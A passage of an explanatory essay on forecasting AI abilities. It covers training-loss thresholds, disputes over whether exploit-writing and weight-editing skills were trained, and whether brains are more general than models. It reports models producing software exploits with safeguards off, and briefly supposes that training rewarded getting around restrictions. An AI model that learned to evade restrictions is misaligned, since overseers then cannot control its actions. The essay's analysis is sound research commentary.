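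Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but admits "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them, and that it was not obvious in advance that the earlier abilities would appear where they did. The range is an extrapolation, as Exame (2026) points out. It is not the limit he wants the industry to adopt, for which he has not yet proposed a figure.

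The essay acknowledges the measure's weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Predicting the next token is not itself a task that anyone cares about. Writing out a chain of reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since even a perfect model could not always predict arbitrary choices in code, such as variable names.

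The unknown minimum makes it hard to say how big an improvement is. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69. That removes 15 per cent of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.3, but 44 per cent if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects that progress will appear to slow near the minimum while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a major new ability could then follow either a large drop in loss or a small one.

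### Similar loss, different abilities

Models with about the same loss seem able to differ greatly in ability, so the loss may not determine what they can do. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the base model and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

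Pachocki could reply that the base model determines what later training can bring out. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. Written reasoning would then have begun to help at GPT-4's loss of 0.91, and reasoning models would be the result. This is plausible, and it fits Pachocki's acknowledgement that reasoning leaves the loss unchanged. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model about a year and a half after GPT-4. Even if 0.91 was a real threshold, reaching it only made the later ability possible, and somebody still had to find the training that produced it.

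On Mowshowitz's reading, if the proposed safety limit had held base models at GPT-4's loss, it would have done little to prevent the improvements between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But Pachocki says that limits should use other measurements as well.

The counterexample depends on the chart being accurate, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, and a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens. Suppose a file has 300 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.90 nats per token, or 270 nats for the whole file. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 270 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 270 nats but the loss per token rises to 1.00. An uncorrected chart would therefore understate the progress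 in pretraining after GPT-4, and later training would deserve less of the credit than Mowshowitz gives it.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The models all predicted the same files, so a small sample need not put them in the wrong order. But it is a weaker basis for assuming that the curve would look the same on other code, let alone on other kinds of text. Pachocki himself says that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

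Changes to the training data could also have altered the shape of the curve. A developer who puts more code into the training text will probably get a lower loss on code, even if the model is no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains. The steep fall in 2026 might be partly due to such a change, though OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power.

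The link between the loss of 0.76 and the mathematical discoveries is suggestive, but a similar link appears whenever two things improve over time. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but asks how much of the correlation comes from "everything" getting better at once. Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after seeing both, and with only a handful of models, he was very likely to find some pattern.

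A better test would compare models with equal losses and different histories, as Du and colleagues did on a smaller scale. Microsoft has made such a comparison possible. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported that its MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokenizer. Mowshowitz quotes him as placing it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss predicts ability, the two models should be about equally capable after the same later training. If one turned out much better at mathematics, the data or the model's design would have to explain the difference. To compare models with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text and so avoids the problem with the 300-token file.

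### Amount, timing and kind

Developers can forecast the amount of progress fairly well if they know how they will train the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But these forecasts assume that the method stays the same. Extending the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 into 2026 would have given a nearly flat loss, but the loss fell steeply. Raschka would like to see the chart plotted against computation instead of dates, which would help to show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

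It is harder to predict when a particular ability will appear. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the example of judging whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, which suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did the task almost perfectly.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Charlie Snell and colleagues, describes a way to get some advance warning of a jump in ability. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that it makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that with more examples the jump appears in weaker models still. They fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, measured where the jump occurred each time, and used the trend to estimate where it would occur with only the few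 examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. They tested the method on four tasks where they already knew the outcome, including MMLU and school mathematics. In the best cases, it predicted the jump using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it.

That is useful warning for a developer planning its next model, though it reaches much less far ahead than the thousandfold and ten-thousandfold extrapolations in the GPT-4 report. It also covers only what larger base models will do. Nobody could have used it in 2023 to predict that reasoning models would arrive the following year, because those models depended on a new kind of training.

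More basically, Snell's method requires somebody to have already thought of the task and collected examples of it. No comparable method exists for predicting which kinds of ability will appear. A rare skill barely affects the loss. In the earlier example, multiplication lowered it by 0.000005 nats, while OpenAI gives its figures to two decimal places. A fall of 0.01 nats could come from two thousand skills of that size or from slightly better guesses about punctuation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on its vertical axis. Pachocki's own statements about the earlier thresholds and the range from 0.68 to 0.70 give no reason to disagree.

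## When a developer says an ability was not trained for, how can that be checked?

Nobody can forecast which abilities a larger model will have, so developers often discover them by testing the finished model, and sometimes announce that they had not trained for them. Outsiders can rarely check this, because only the developer has the training data and the record of what it rewarded. The public evidence is unusually good for computer security, where Anthropic's models improved very quickly in 2026.

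### Two exploits, then 181

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in it and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not allow. Early in 2026, Anthropic's models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in the Firefox browser but produced only two working exploits for them in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected partners, produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more attempts.

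They wrote that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they attributed to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

It helps to know how big the jump was before asking where the skill came from. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The margin of error is wide, from 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure exploitation, and Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether the model was also a big advance at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline, but the search for flaws had also become far better funded. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl,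 a heavily audited program that other AI scanners had already examined. The jump that needs explaining is therefore mainly in exploitation.

The word "explicitly" means Anthropic's sentence could be true of several kinds of training. Anthropic might have set the model no security tasks at all, tasks about finding and repairing flaws but none about exploiting them, or a general collection of programming tasks that happened to include a few exploits. Exploitation would count as untargeted in all three cases, since nobody deliberately included a task for it, but it would be much less surprising in a model that had practised something very similar.

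### Where the skill could have come from

Carlini and colleagues' explanation is plausible because exploiting a flaw and debugging both involve reading unfamiliar code, predicting what it will do and trying again when the prediction fails. These skills needn't have improved suddenly, either. An exploit takes many steps, so small gains on each step can sharply raise the rate of complete successes, as they did for the ten-token answers.

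Some AI researchers outside Anthropic suspect, without inside information, that the company deliberately trained Mythos Preview on security tasks. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so the field suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and there is plenty of software to practise on. The model also improved much more in security than in most other fields, whereas a general improvement might be expected to be more even. These are good reasons to think such training would have worked, but weaker reasons to think it took place. If it did, Anthropic's statement would be false or at least very misleading. The uneven improvement doesn't prove that it did, because performance on tasks with many steps can improve abruptly without any special training.

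A third possibility, between these two, is that Mythos Preview's exploits came from transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improved its performance on another. Anthropic had a small research team work on making an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, better at finding and repairing flaws. The team deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Anthropic kept similar tasks in its later training, Mythos Preview may have had a lot of practice at work closely related to exploitation. Transfer would fit the results of Opus 4.6, which was good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, but it doesn't explain why exploitation improved so much in the next model.

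Some training episodes may also have accidentally rewarded the model for getting around restrictions, which would have given it relevant practice that nobody planned.

More than one of these explanations may be true, and the timing of the improvement could help tell them apart. Epoch AI notes that an early copy of Mythos Preview, saved during its development, was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in security tests. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Anthropic could look up what training the model received between the two. For anyone else, the late improvement fits every explanation, because developers can add general programming training at that stage as easily as security training.

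### Leaving security tasks out

In July 2026, Anthropic published something closer to a controlled comparison. It said it had intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 5 on security tasks, as it had with the previous version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, which came after Mythos Preview. Anthropic turned off the models' safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models could do without its filters.

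| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code: targets with a flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source code: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress (250 attempts) | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: working exploits (250 attempts) | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits (410 attempts) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

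In the open-source test, which has about 830 targets, Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but completed fewer than a third as many exploits. The gap in exploitation was smaller in two other tests. Opus 5 produced 59 per cent as many working exploits as Mythos 5 in Firefox, and 75 per cent as many on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

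Anthropic also treats partial progress in the Firefox test as a sign of skill at finding flaws. But the model is given the flaws at the start, so partial progress has more to do with choosing a promising one and beginning to exploit it. It is more useful to compare how often each model turned a partial success into a working exploit. Opus 4.8 did so in 13 per cent of cases (22 of 172), Opus 5 in 60 per cent and Mythos 5 in 98 per cent.

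Suppose that finishing takes five more steps, all equally reliable and independent. To match these rates, Opus 4.8 would have to get each step right 66 per cent of the time, Opus 5 would need 90 per cent and Mythos 5 would need 99.6 per cent. The number of steps is invented, but the calculation shows that a model could finish many more exploits just by making fewer mistakes, even if the weaker models can also do every step.

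The comparison between the two Opus models is the best evidence for general gains. Anthropic says it deliberately trained neither for security, yet complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Newer training text might explain some of that increase, because Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026 and both ExploitBench and the Firefox test use flaws that someone had already found. CyScenarioBench is a useful check because its designers wrote new scenarios and keep them private. Opus 5 still improved on it, though by much less, and Anthropic used only nine of its challenges. The smaller gain may mean that public text helped with the other tests, or only that CyScenarioBench measures something different, the ability to plan and carry out a whole operation.

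Leaving security tasks out of Opus 5's training can explain the gap between it and Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5 trained on such tasks. In April, Anthropic denied explicitly training Mythos Preview for security abilities. That statement doesn't cover Mythos 5, but the two Mythos models had similar abilities. Either Anthropic changed its training between them, or the Mythos models had more security-related practice than "did not explicitly train" suggests, or something else accounts for much of the gap.

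Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that avoiding security tasks made a difference but suspects that size is also "key". He thinks a bigger model gains more on the most complex tasks than on everyday ones, which would also make the models nearly equal at finding flaws but unequal at exploiting them. The models may differ in other training too. To isolate the effect of the security tasks, an experimenter would train two copies of one model and change only those tasks, but Anthropic was making products.

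The gap may also be smaller than Anthropic's tests suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute tried an earlier version of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks and judged it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. That version completed one network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a harder one, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model, but averaged fewer steps than the Mythos models. The networks had no human defenders. Mowshowitz looked at the same results and still wouldn't put Opus 5 in the Mythos category, though he could see why the institute did.

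Apart from the institute's findings, the account comes from Anthropic, which also decides what counts as a security task. Fixing a bug is ordinary programming work, but some bugs are security flaws. A company could therefore remove everything it labelled "security" and still leave many tasks that teach the same skill.

### Rewriting another model's weights

In a later case, the argument is instead about what the model had read. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, published a blog post with Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They reported that it could interpret and edit the weights of small neural networks. Weights make up nearly all of a network's adjustable numbers, or parameters. From a list of these numbers, Astra worked out that a small network had learned to play the video game Pong. It also wrote the weights of a network that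 played Go, though hardly anyone can choose such numbers by hand.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with about 800 million parameters, often repeated itself when it answered mathematics questions, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. In an initial test, 85 of 96 answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could examine and change the model's weights with code, and could try the model on practice questions a limited number of times. It traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

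Astra had not taught the model mathematics. Takehi and his colleagues tried the same thing with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself, and its score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. They concluded that editing weights can remove an obstacle to an ability that a model already has, but may not be able to create a new ability. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found with gradients also stop a small language model from looping, so correcting this kind of fault does not require Astra's method. But finding the fault among 800 million weights and correcting it without gradient descent is an unusual skill.

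Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the work, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) lists several such experiments, including methods for locating and changing a fact in a language model's weights, and a public competition to build the smallest network that can add two ten-digit numbers, in which some entrants set the weights by hand.

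Barez's explanation could be right even if nobody aimed for the ability. OpenAI may have included the papers only because they were part of a huge collection of scientific text, and the model could still have learned the skill from them. His explanation does count against the stronger claim that Astra worked out how to read weights without human examples.

Ahmed tested a related question on a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. He trained small networks of about 125,000 parameters to classify images, then gave Opus 5.5 all their weights as text, with no tools and no information about the images. Opus 5.5 made some impressive deductions. For example, it inferred from the weights of a network stopped after three training updates that there had been about three.

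Opus 5.5 did much worse when it had to identify what a network's outputs meant. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs with ten classes, numbered in a standard order. Opus 5.5 recognised networks trained on it with about 90 per cent confidence. Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs so that the vehicles moved to positions that normally belong to animals. The network worked as well as before. Opus 5.5 correctly found that the four relocated outputs belonged together, but it still used the standard names and labelled automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. It also examined a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, and identified the training data as photographs of animals and the output for trees as "frog".

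So Opus 5.5 calculated some things from the weights and filled in others from memory, which partly supports Barez. But the evidence is thin because Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and following so many numbers without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Astra had code and trial runs when it repaired Qwen, and a repair that raises a model's score works even if the reasoning behind it came partly from memory.

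### Four checks

Experiments and training records could establish the facts in these disputes. Checking a claim that an ability was not trained for means finding out what the training data contained, what the training rewarded, what happens when someone removes related tasks from training, and whether the skill goes beyond the most similar skill that was trained.

Searching the training data can show whether a model had already seen the answers. Brown and colleagues did this for GPT-3, looking for its addition problems in the training text. Carlini and colleagues avoided the need for a search by asking Mythos Preview to look for flaws that nobody had reported, which it cannot have memorised. It may still have read thousands of descriptions of similar flaws, so finding a new one rules out recall of the answer but not training in the skill. For Astra, the search would have to cover published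 methods as well as published weights.

An auditor would have to check the rewards separately by reading a sample of the answers that earned them, because a list of tasks shows what developers meant to teach, while the model learns from whatever the automatic check accepts. For Mythos Preview, this would be the most direct way to tell whether the ability came from general gains or deliberate security training. It might matter for Astra too, because a company that wants its models to help with AI research could well reward them for repairing small networks, which would make that skill a target of training.

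Records of this kind show what a model could have learned from, but to find out what it needed, something has to be removed, as when Van Hofwegen and colleagues tested bacteria without the citrate transporter gene. A similar test here would train several copies of one model, the first without exploitation tasks and the second without either those or tasks about finding and repairing flaws. If the first copy could still produce exploits and the second could not, the ability would be a case of transfer from repair. Another copy should lose the same number of unrelated tasks, because a model may get worse simply from having less practice. Nobody is likely to do this with a model as expensive as Mythos 5. Smaller models would be affordable, but they might be too weak to produce exploits even with all the tasks, which would make the comparison uninformative.

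Finally, an ability that goes no further than something the model practised hardly needs a special explanation. Opus 5's 131 Firefox exploits are far from anything it trained on if it practised only ordinary programming, but much closer if its programming tasks included hundreds of security repairs. How close they are depends on the training record and on how broadly someone describes the skill, since "working with code" covers both programming and writing exploits.

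A test like Ahmed's, which used a renumbered network, could make this comparison more exact. The renumbering preserved everything that a reader could work out from the weights and changed only what a reader might remember, and Opus 5.5 then got the names wrong. A similar test for Astra would use a type of network that nobody has written about, with a fault that nobody has published. Ahmed also proposes giving a model a network's weights and a single input and asking for the exact output, a task where knowing which networks are famous would not help.

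## Are brains general-purpose and current models not?

Many critics think language models generally behave as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the renumbered network, solving problems that resemble their training data and failing on others. If so, we may learn little about language models from the comparison with evolution.

The strongest form of the objection is that natural selection produced a brain that can learn almost anything, rather than an ability to prove theorems, and people used that brain to invent mathematics. Training produces a network fitted to its data, whose parameters stop changing when the developer releases it. On this view, human history shows what a general-purpose learner can achieve, but it isn't evidence about systems that lack that general ability to learn.

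Much of this objection is right. Every mathematician has to learn the subject, and chatbots don't normally change their parameters in response to what users tell them. The doubtful claims are that brains are general-purpose and that trained networks are not. "General" can mean that a system can already do many kinds of task or that it can learn new kinds, and the objection may hold for only one of these meanings.

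### Is training like evolution or like growing up?

The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold roughly six billion bits. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, or about 16,000 for every bit, so genes can't list the connections one by one. They supply rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections with experience during a person's life. Natural selection acts on those rules over generations.

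| Process | What changes | What happens to the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Offspring inherit them |
| Learning within a life | Connections in a brain | They die with the individual, apart from what others have learned |
| Training a model | The network's parameters | Every copy of the model has them |
| Learning from a prompt | The network's activity | They end with the conversation, apart from saved notes |

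Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that training resembles learning within a lifetime much more than it resembles evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly start to grow much faster. If a brain changes twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution makes one. Pope calculates that even if humans pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

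For his estimate, he arbitrarily counts one change in one brain as equal to a whole generation of selection. He also writes as if other animals passed nothing on, although young chimpanzees and songbirds learn from their elders. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be much faster than genes.

Pope attributes the breadth of human abilities to culture, which kept expanding what people could learn from, and doubts that a small change in the brain's design produced it. This weakens the objection, because if much of our generality lies in accumulated knowledge, a model trained on books and code has access to a lot of that knowledge from the start.

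However, Pope thinks that once we know why human abilities took off, and see that AI developers use a different mechanism, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress. This is sensible advice for predicting its speed. But even with that explanation, evolution remains a case in which optimising for one thing led to abilities of quite another kind.

Unlike growing up, training also produces a mechanism for learning. Gradient descent creates the attention heads that let a model learn from its prompt, and these heads work on new tasks while the parameters stay fixed. In this respect, gradient descent corresponds to evolution and reading a prompt corresponds to learning during a lifetime. But the same parameters also store facts, as an adult's brain does, so training corresponds partly to evolution and partly to lifetime learning.

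The "lifetimes" differ greatly in length. A model in pretraining typically reads a few thousand tokens before starting on unrelated text, whereas Pope's young adult has made a billion updates. Pretraining therefore rewards machinery that learns within a document, but does little to reward machinery that learns over years. Reinforcement learning on long tasks extends the period only to the length of the task.

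Developers also select when they choose between designs. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry (2025) compares this with domestication, because people decide which models to develop and release, much as breeders decide which dogs mate. Boudry asks whether AI systems will become selfish, but the comparison applies to abilities too. A developer who wants a model that learns on the job can keep looking for a suitable design, even if training on text prediction would never favour it.

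Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, has questioned the other half of the comparison. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait in particular circumstances, and that selection can reverse direction when those circumstances change. For example, bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote spread when the bacteria around them lack the antidote. Once most of the surrounding bacteria have it, making the toxin wastes energy and selection favours cells that don't.

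Evolution never exerted a constant pressure towards general intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, and most lineages have done well with small ones or none. Flexible learners spread only where the benefits of flexibility outweighed its drawbacks. The formula for a language model's loss stays the same, but the skills that lower it further change as the model learns common ones and then rarer ones. Whether training favours a general learner therefore depends on the text and tasks, just as it depended on the environment in evolution.

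### How flexible is a brain?

The best evidence for a general-purpose brain concerns the cortex, the folded outer sheet that is heavily involved in seeing, hearing, planning and using language. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that responds to touch. He found that neurons directly below one another responded to the same type of stimulus at roughly the same place on the body. In 1978 he proposed that columns like these repeat across the whole cortex with much the same internal wiring. On this view, one area handles vision and another handles hearing mainly because their inputs and outputs differ.

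Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this idea in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000). Ferrets are born with immature brains, so the researchers could redirect nerve fibres from the eye into the pathway that normally serves hearing, which they did on one side of the brain. They trained the animals through the normal side to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. They then showed a light where only the rewired side could detect it. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they apparently experienced the signal in their auditory cortex as something seen. With the rewired side, they could also tell patterns of stripes apart, though less finely than with normal vision.

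Something similar happens in people, without surgery. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues reported in 1997 that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex caused people who had been blind from an early age to make mistakes when reading Braille. An area that normally handles sight had become involved in reading by touch.

These experiments show that a patch of cortex can take on some work that evolution did not shape it for, but not that it can take on every kind of work. Sight, hearing and touch all involve patterns that vary over space or time, and the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones. Cortical areas also differ in the thickness of their layers and the density of their cells, and the cortex is only part of the brain.

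Other experiments show how much learning depends on what an animal is prepared to notice. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. They made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats made ill avoided the flavour but not the lights and clicks, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Rats can easily learn that food makes them sick or that a noise comes before pain, but a completely general learner would have found the other pairings just as easy.

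The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the human mind consists largely of such specialised mechanisms, and compare it to a Swiss Army knife. They argue that a good rule for choosing food is a bad rule for choosing a mate, and that a learner with no built-in guidance would have to sort through endless irrelevant correlations.

Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks it. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. In the 1980s, Cosmides gave students the same problem with an invented tribal rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters found the right cards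 when the story presented cassava as a privilege that men had to earn, compared with about a fifth when it presented the rule as a fact about who ate what.

Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats. This is disputed, because Dan Sperber and colleagues showed in 1995 that people also do well on rules unrelated to cheating if the story draws attention to the case that would break them. Either way, people who can solve a problem in one setting often fail to solve it in another.

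The brain therefore seems to be a flexible learner with many head starts. This is enough for the objection, which only requires brains to be far more general than current models. But it also means that finding biases or blind spots in models doesn't by itself establish the difference.

### Chess, Turing machines and free lunches

A public argument about whether human intelligence is general at all began in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, an AI pioneer who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." One of his examples was chess. Playing it well means looking ahead through many possible sequences of moves, and people don't have the memory to search them widely.

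Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess, science and the 747. He called a system general if it could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that it is not particularly hard to write a chess program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player. People call Carlsen good at chess because they compare him with other people. They add that even if a brain could in theory compute anything, it has limited memory, time and attention, so it can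 handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that each of a brain's 100 trillion connections stores five bits, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. A rule that gives a yes or no verdict after fifty yes-or-no questions has to cover 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, possible sets of answers. Listing a verdict for each set takes one bit, so the full list needs more than twice the brain's storage. Most of these rules wouldn't fit in a brain, because nearly all of them have no pattern and can only be stated by listing every verdict. But nobody will ever need to learn a rule without a pattern, so this limit doesn't show that people are narrow on the problems that the world contains.

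Hassabis's test has the opposite weakness. Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computer program by hand, but so could an old laptop with unlimited memory. Running any given program is much easier than finding the right one from experience in the time available. Hassabis also said that "AI foundation models", like brains, are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program). The objector therefore can't use his defence of human generality to distinguish brains from models. LeCun's view doesn't help either, because he denies that brains are general.

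Neither man thought that AI had caught up. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and that LeCun also rejected language models as a route to it. They must therefore see some difference between brains and current models other than universality in theory.

Both sides also mention the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. Suppose four objects are each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner who knows that the first three labels are all 1 has to guess the fourth. Two of the sixteen possible labellings fit what the learner knows, one ending in 1 and one ending in 0. If all sixteen are equally likely, guessing 1 is no better than guessing 0, and the same is true whatever the first three labels are. Averaged over every possible labelling, a learner that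 expects patterns to continue does no better than one that expects them to break.

So any learner, whether a rat, a person or a neural network, must make assumptions that suit its problems if it is to do better than chance. But the theorems average over all possible worlds, most of which have no patterns. Our world does have patterns, such as objects falling when dropped, so some learners can beat others on every problem that either will ever meet.

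Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that true generality is infeasible and that specialised systems will win. They also say that a system dividing limited energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is a separate argument about resources, and it works only if the tasks have little in common. Learning algebra helps with physics, accounting and programming, so a system that learns all four doesn't have to start from scratch each time. A specialist may be cheaper or better at a particular job, but the theorems don't show that it must be.

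### Games without instructions

LeCun has since made the objection easier to test. He argues that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training. The Decoder reports that he cited "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know," a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget.

François Chollet proposed a way to measure something similar in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. By this standard, Carlsen's losses to computers don't matter much. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself while learning chess, which would take someone playing twenty games a day about 6,000 years.

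Chollet also designed puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Making language models larger helped very little, but reasoning models brought progress in late 2024. The foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests later suspected that developers' models had been trained on many similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, correctly used green for the number 3, though nothing in its prompt linked numbers to colours.

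The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harder test made of short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and similarities to existing games. They tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two finished every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical person might not solve them all.

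The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If successful people typically take *h* moves to finish a level and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25 per cent. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number, so a completed level is worth at least about 4 per cent. An unfinished one is worth nothing, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

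When the games came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had five levels, a model as efficient as a person could get that score by finishing only the first level in four of the 55 games. The designers made the first levels so easy that random key presses sometimes succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 per cent and solved five games that no model had solved before.

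ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from September. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, or "harness", and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing long sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent. As TNW explains, many reports, including its own, compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent instead.

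The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes and discards its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long. Neither change gives the model any information about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described their effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official harness.

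Astra's results at different settings also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With its own memory system, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. Human players kept their memories between moves, so the higher scores seem more relevant to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

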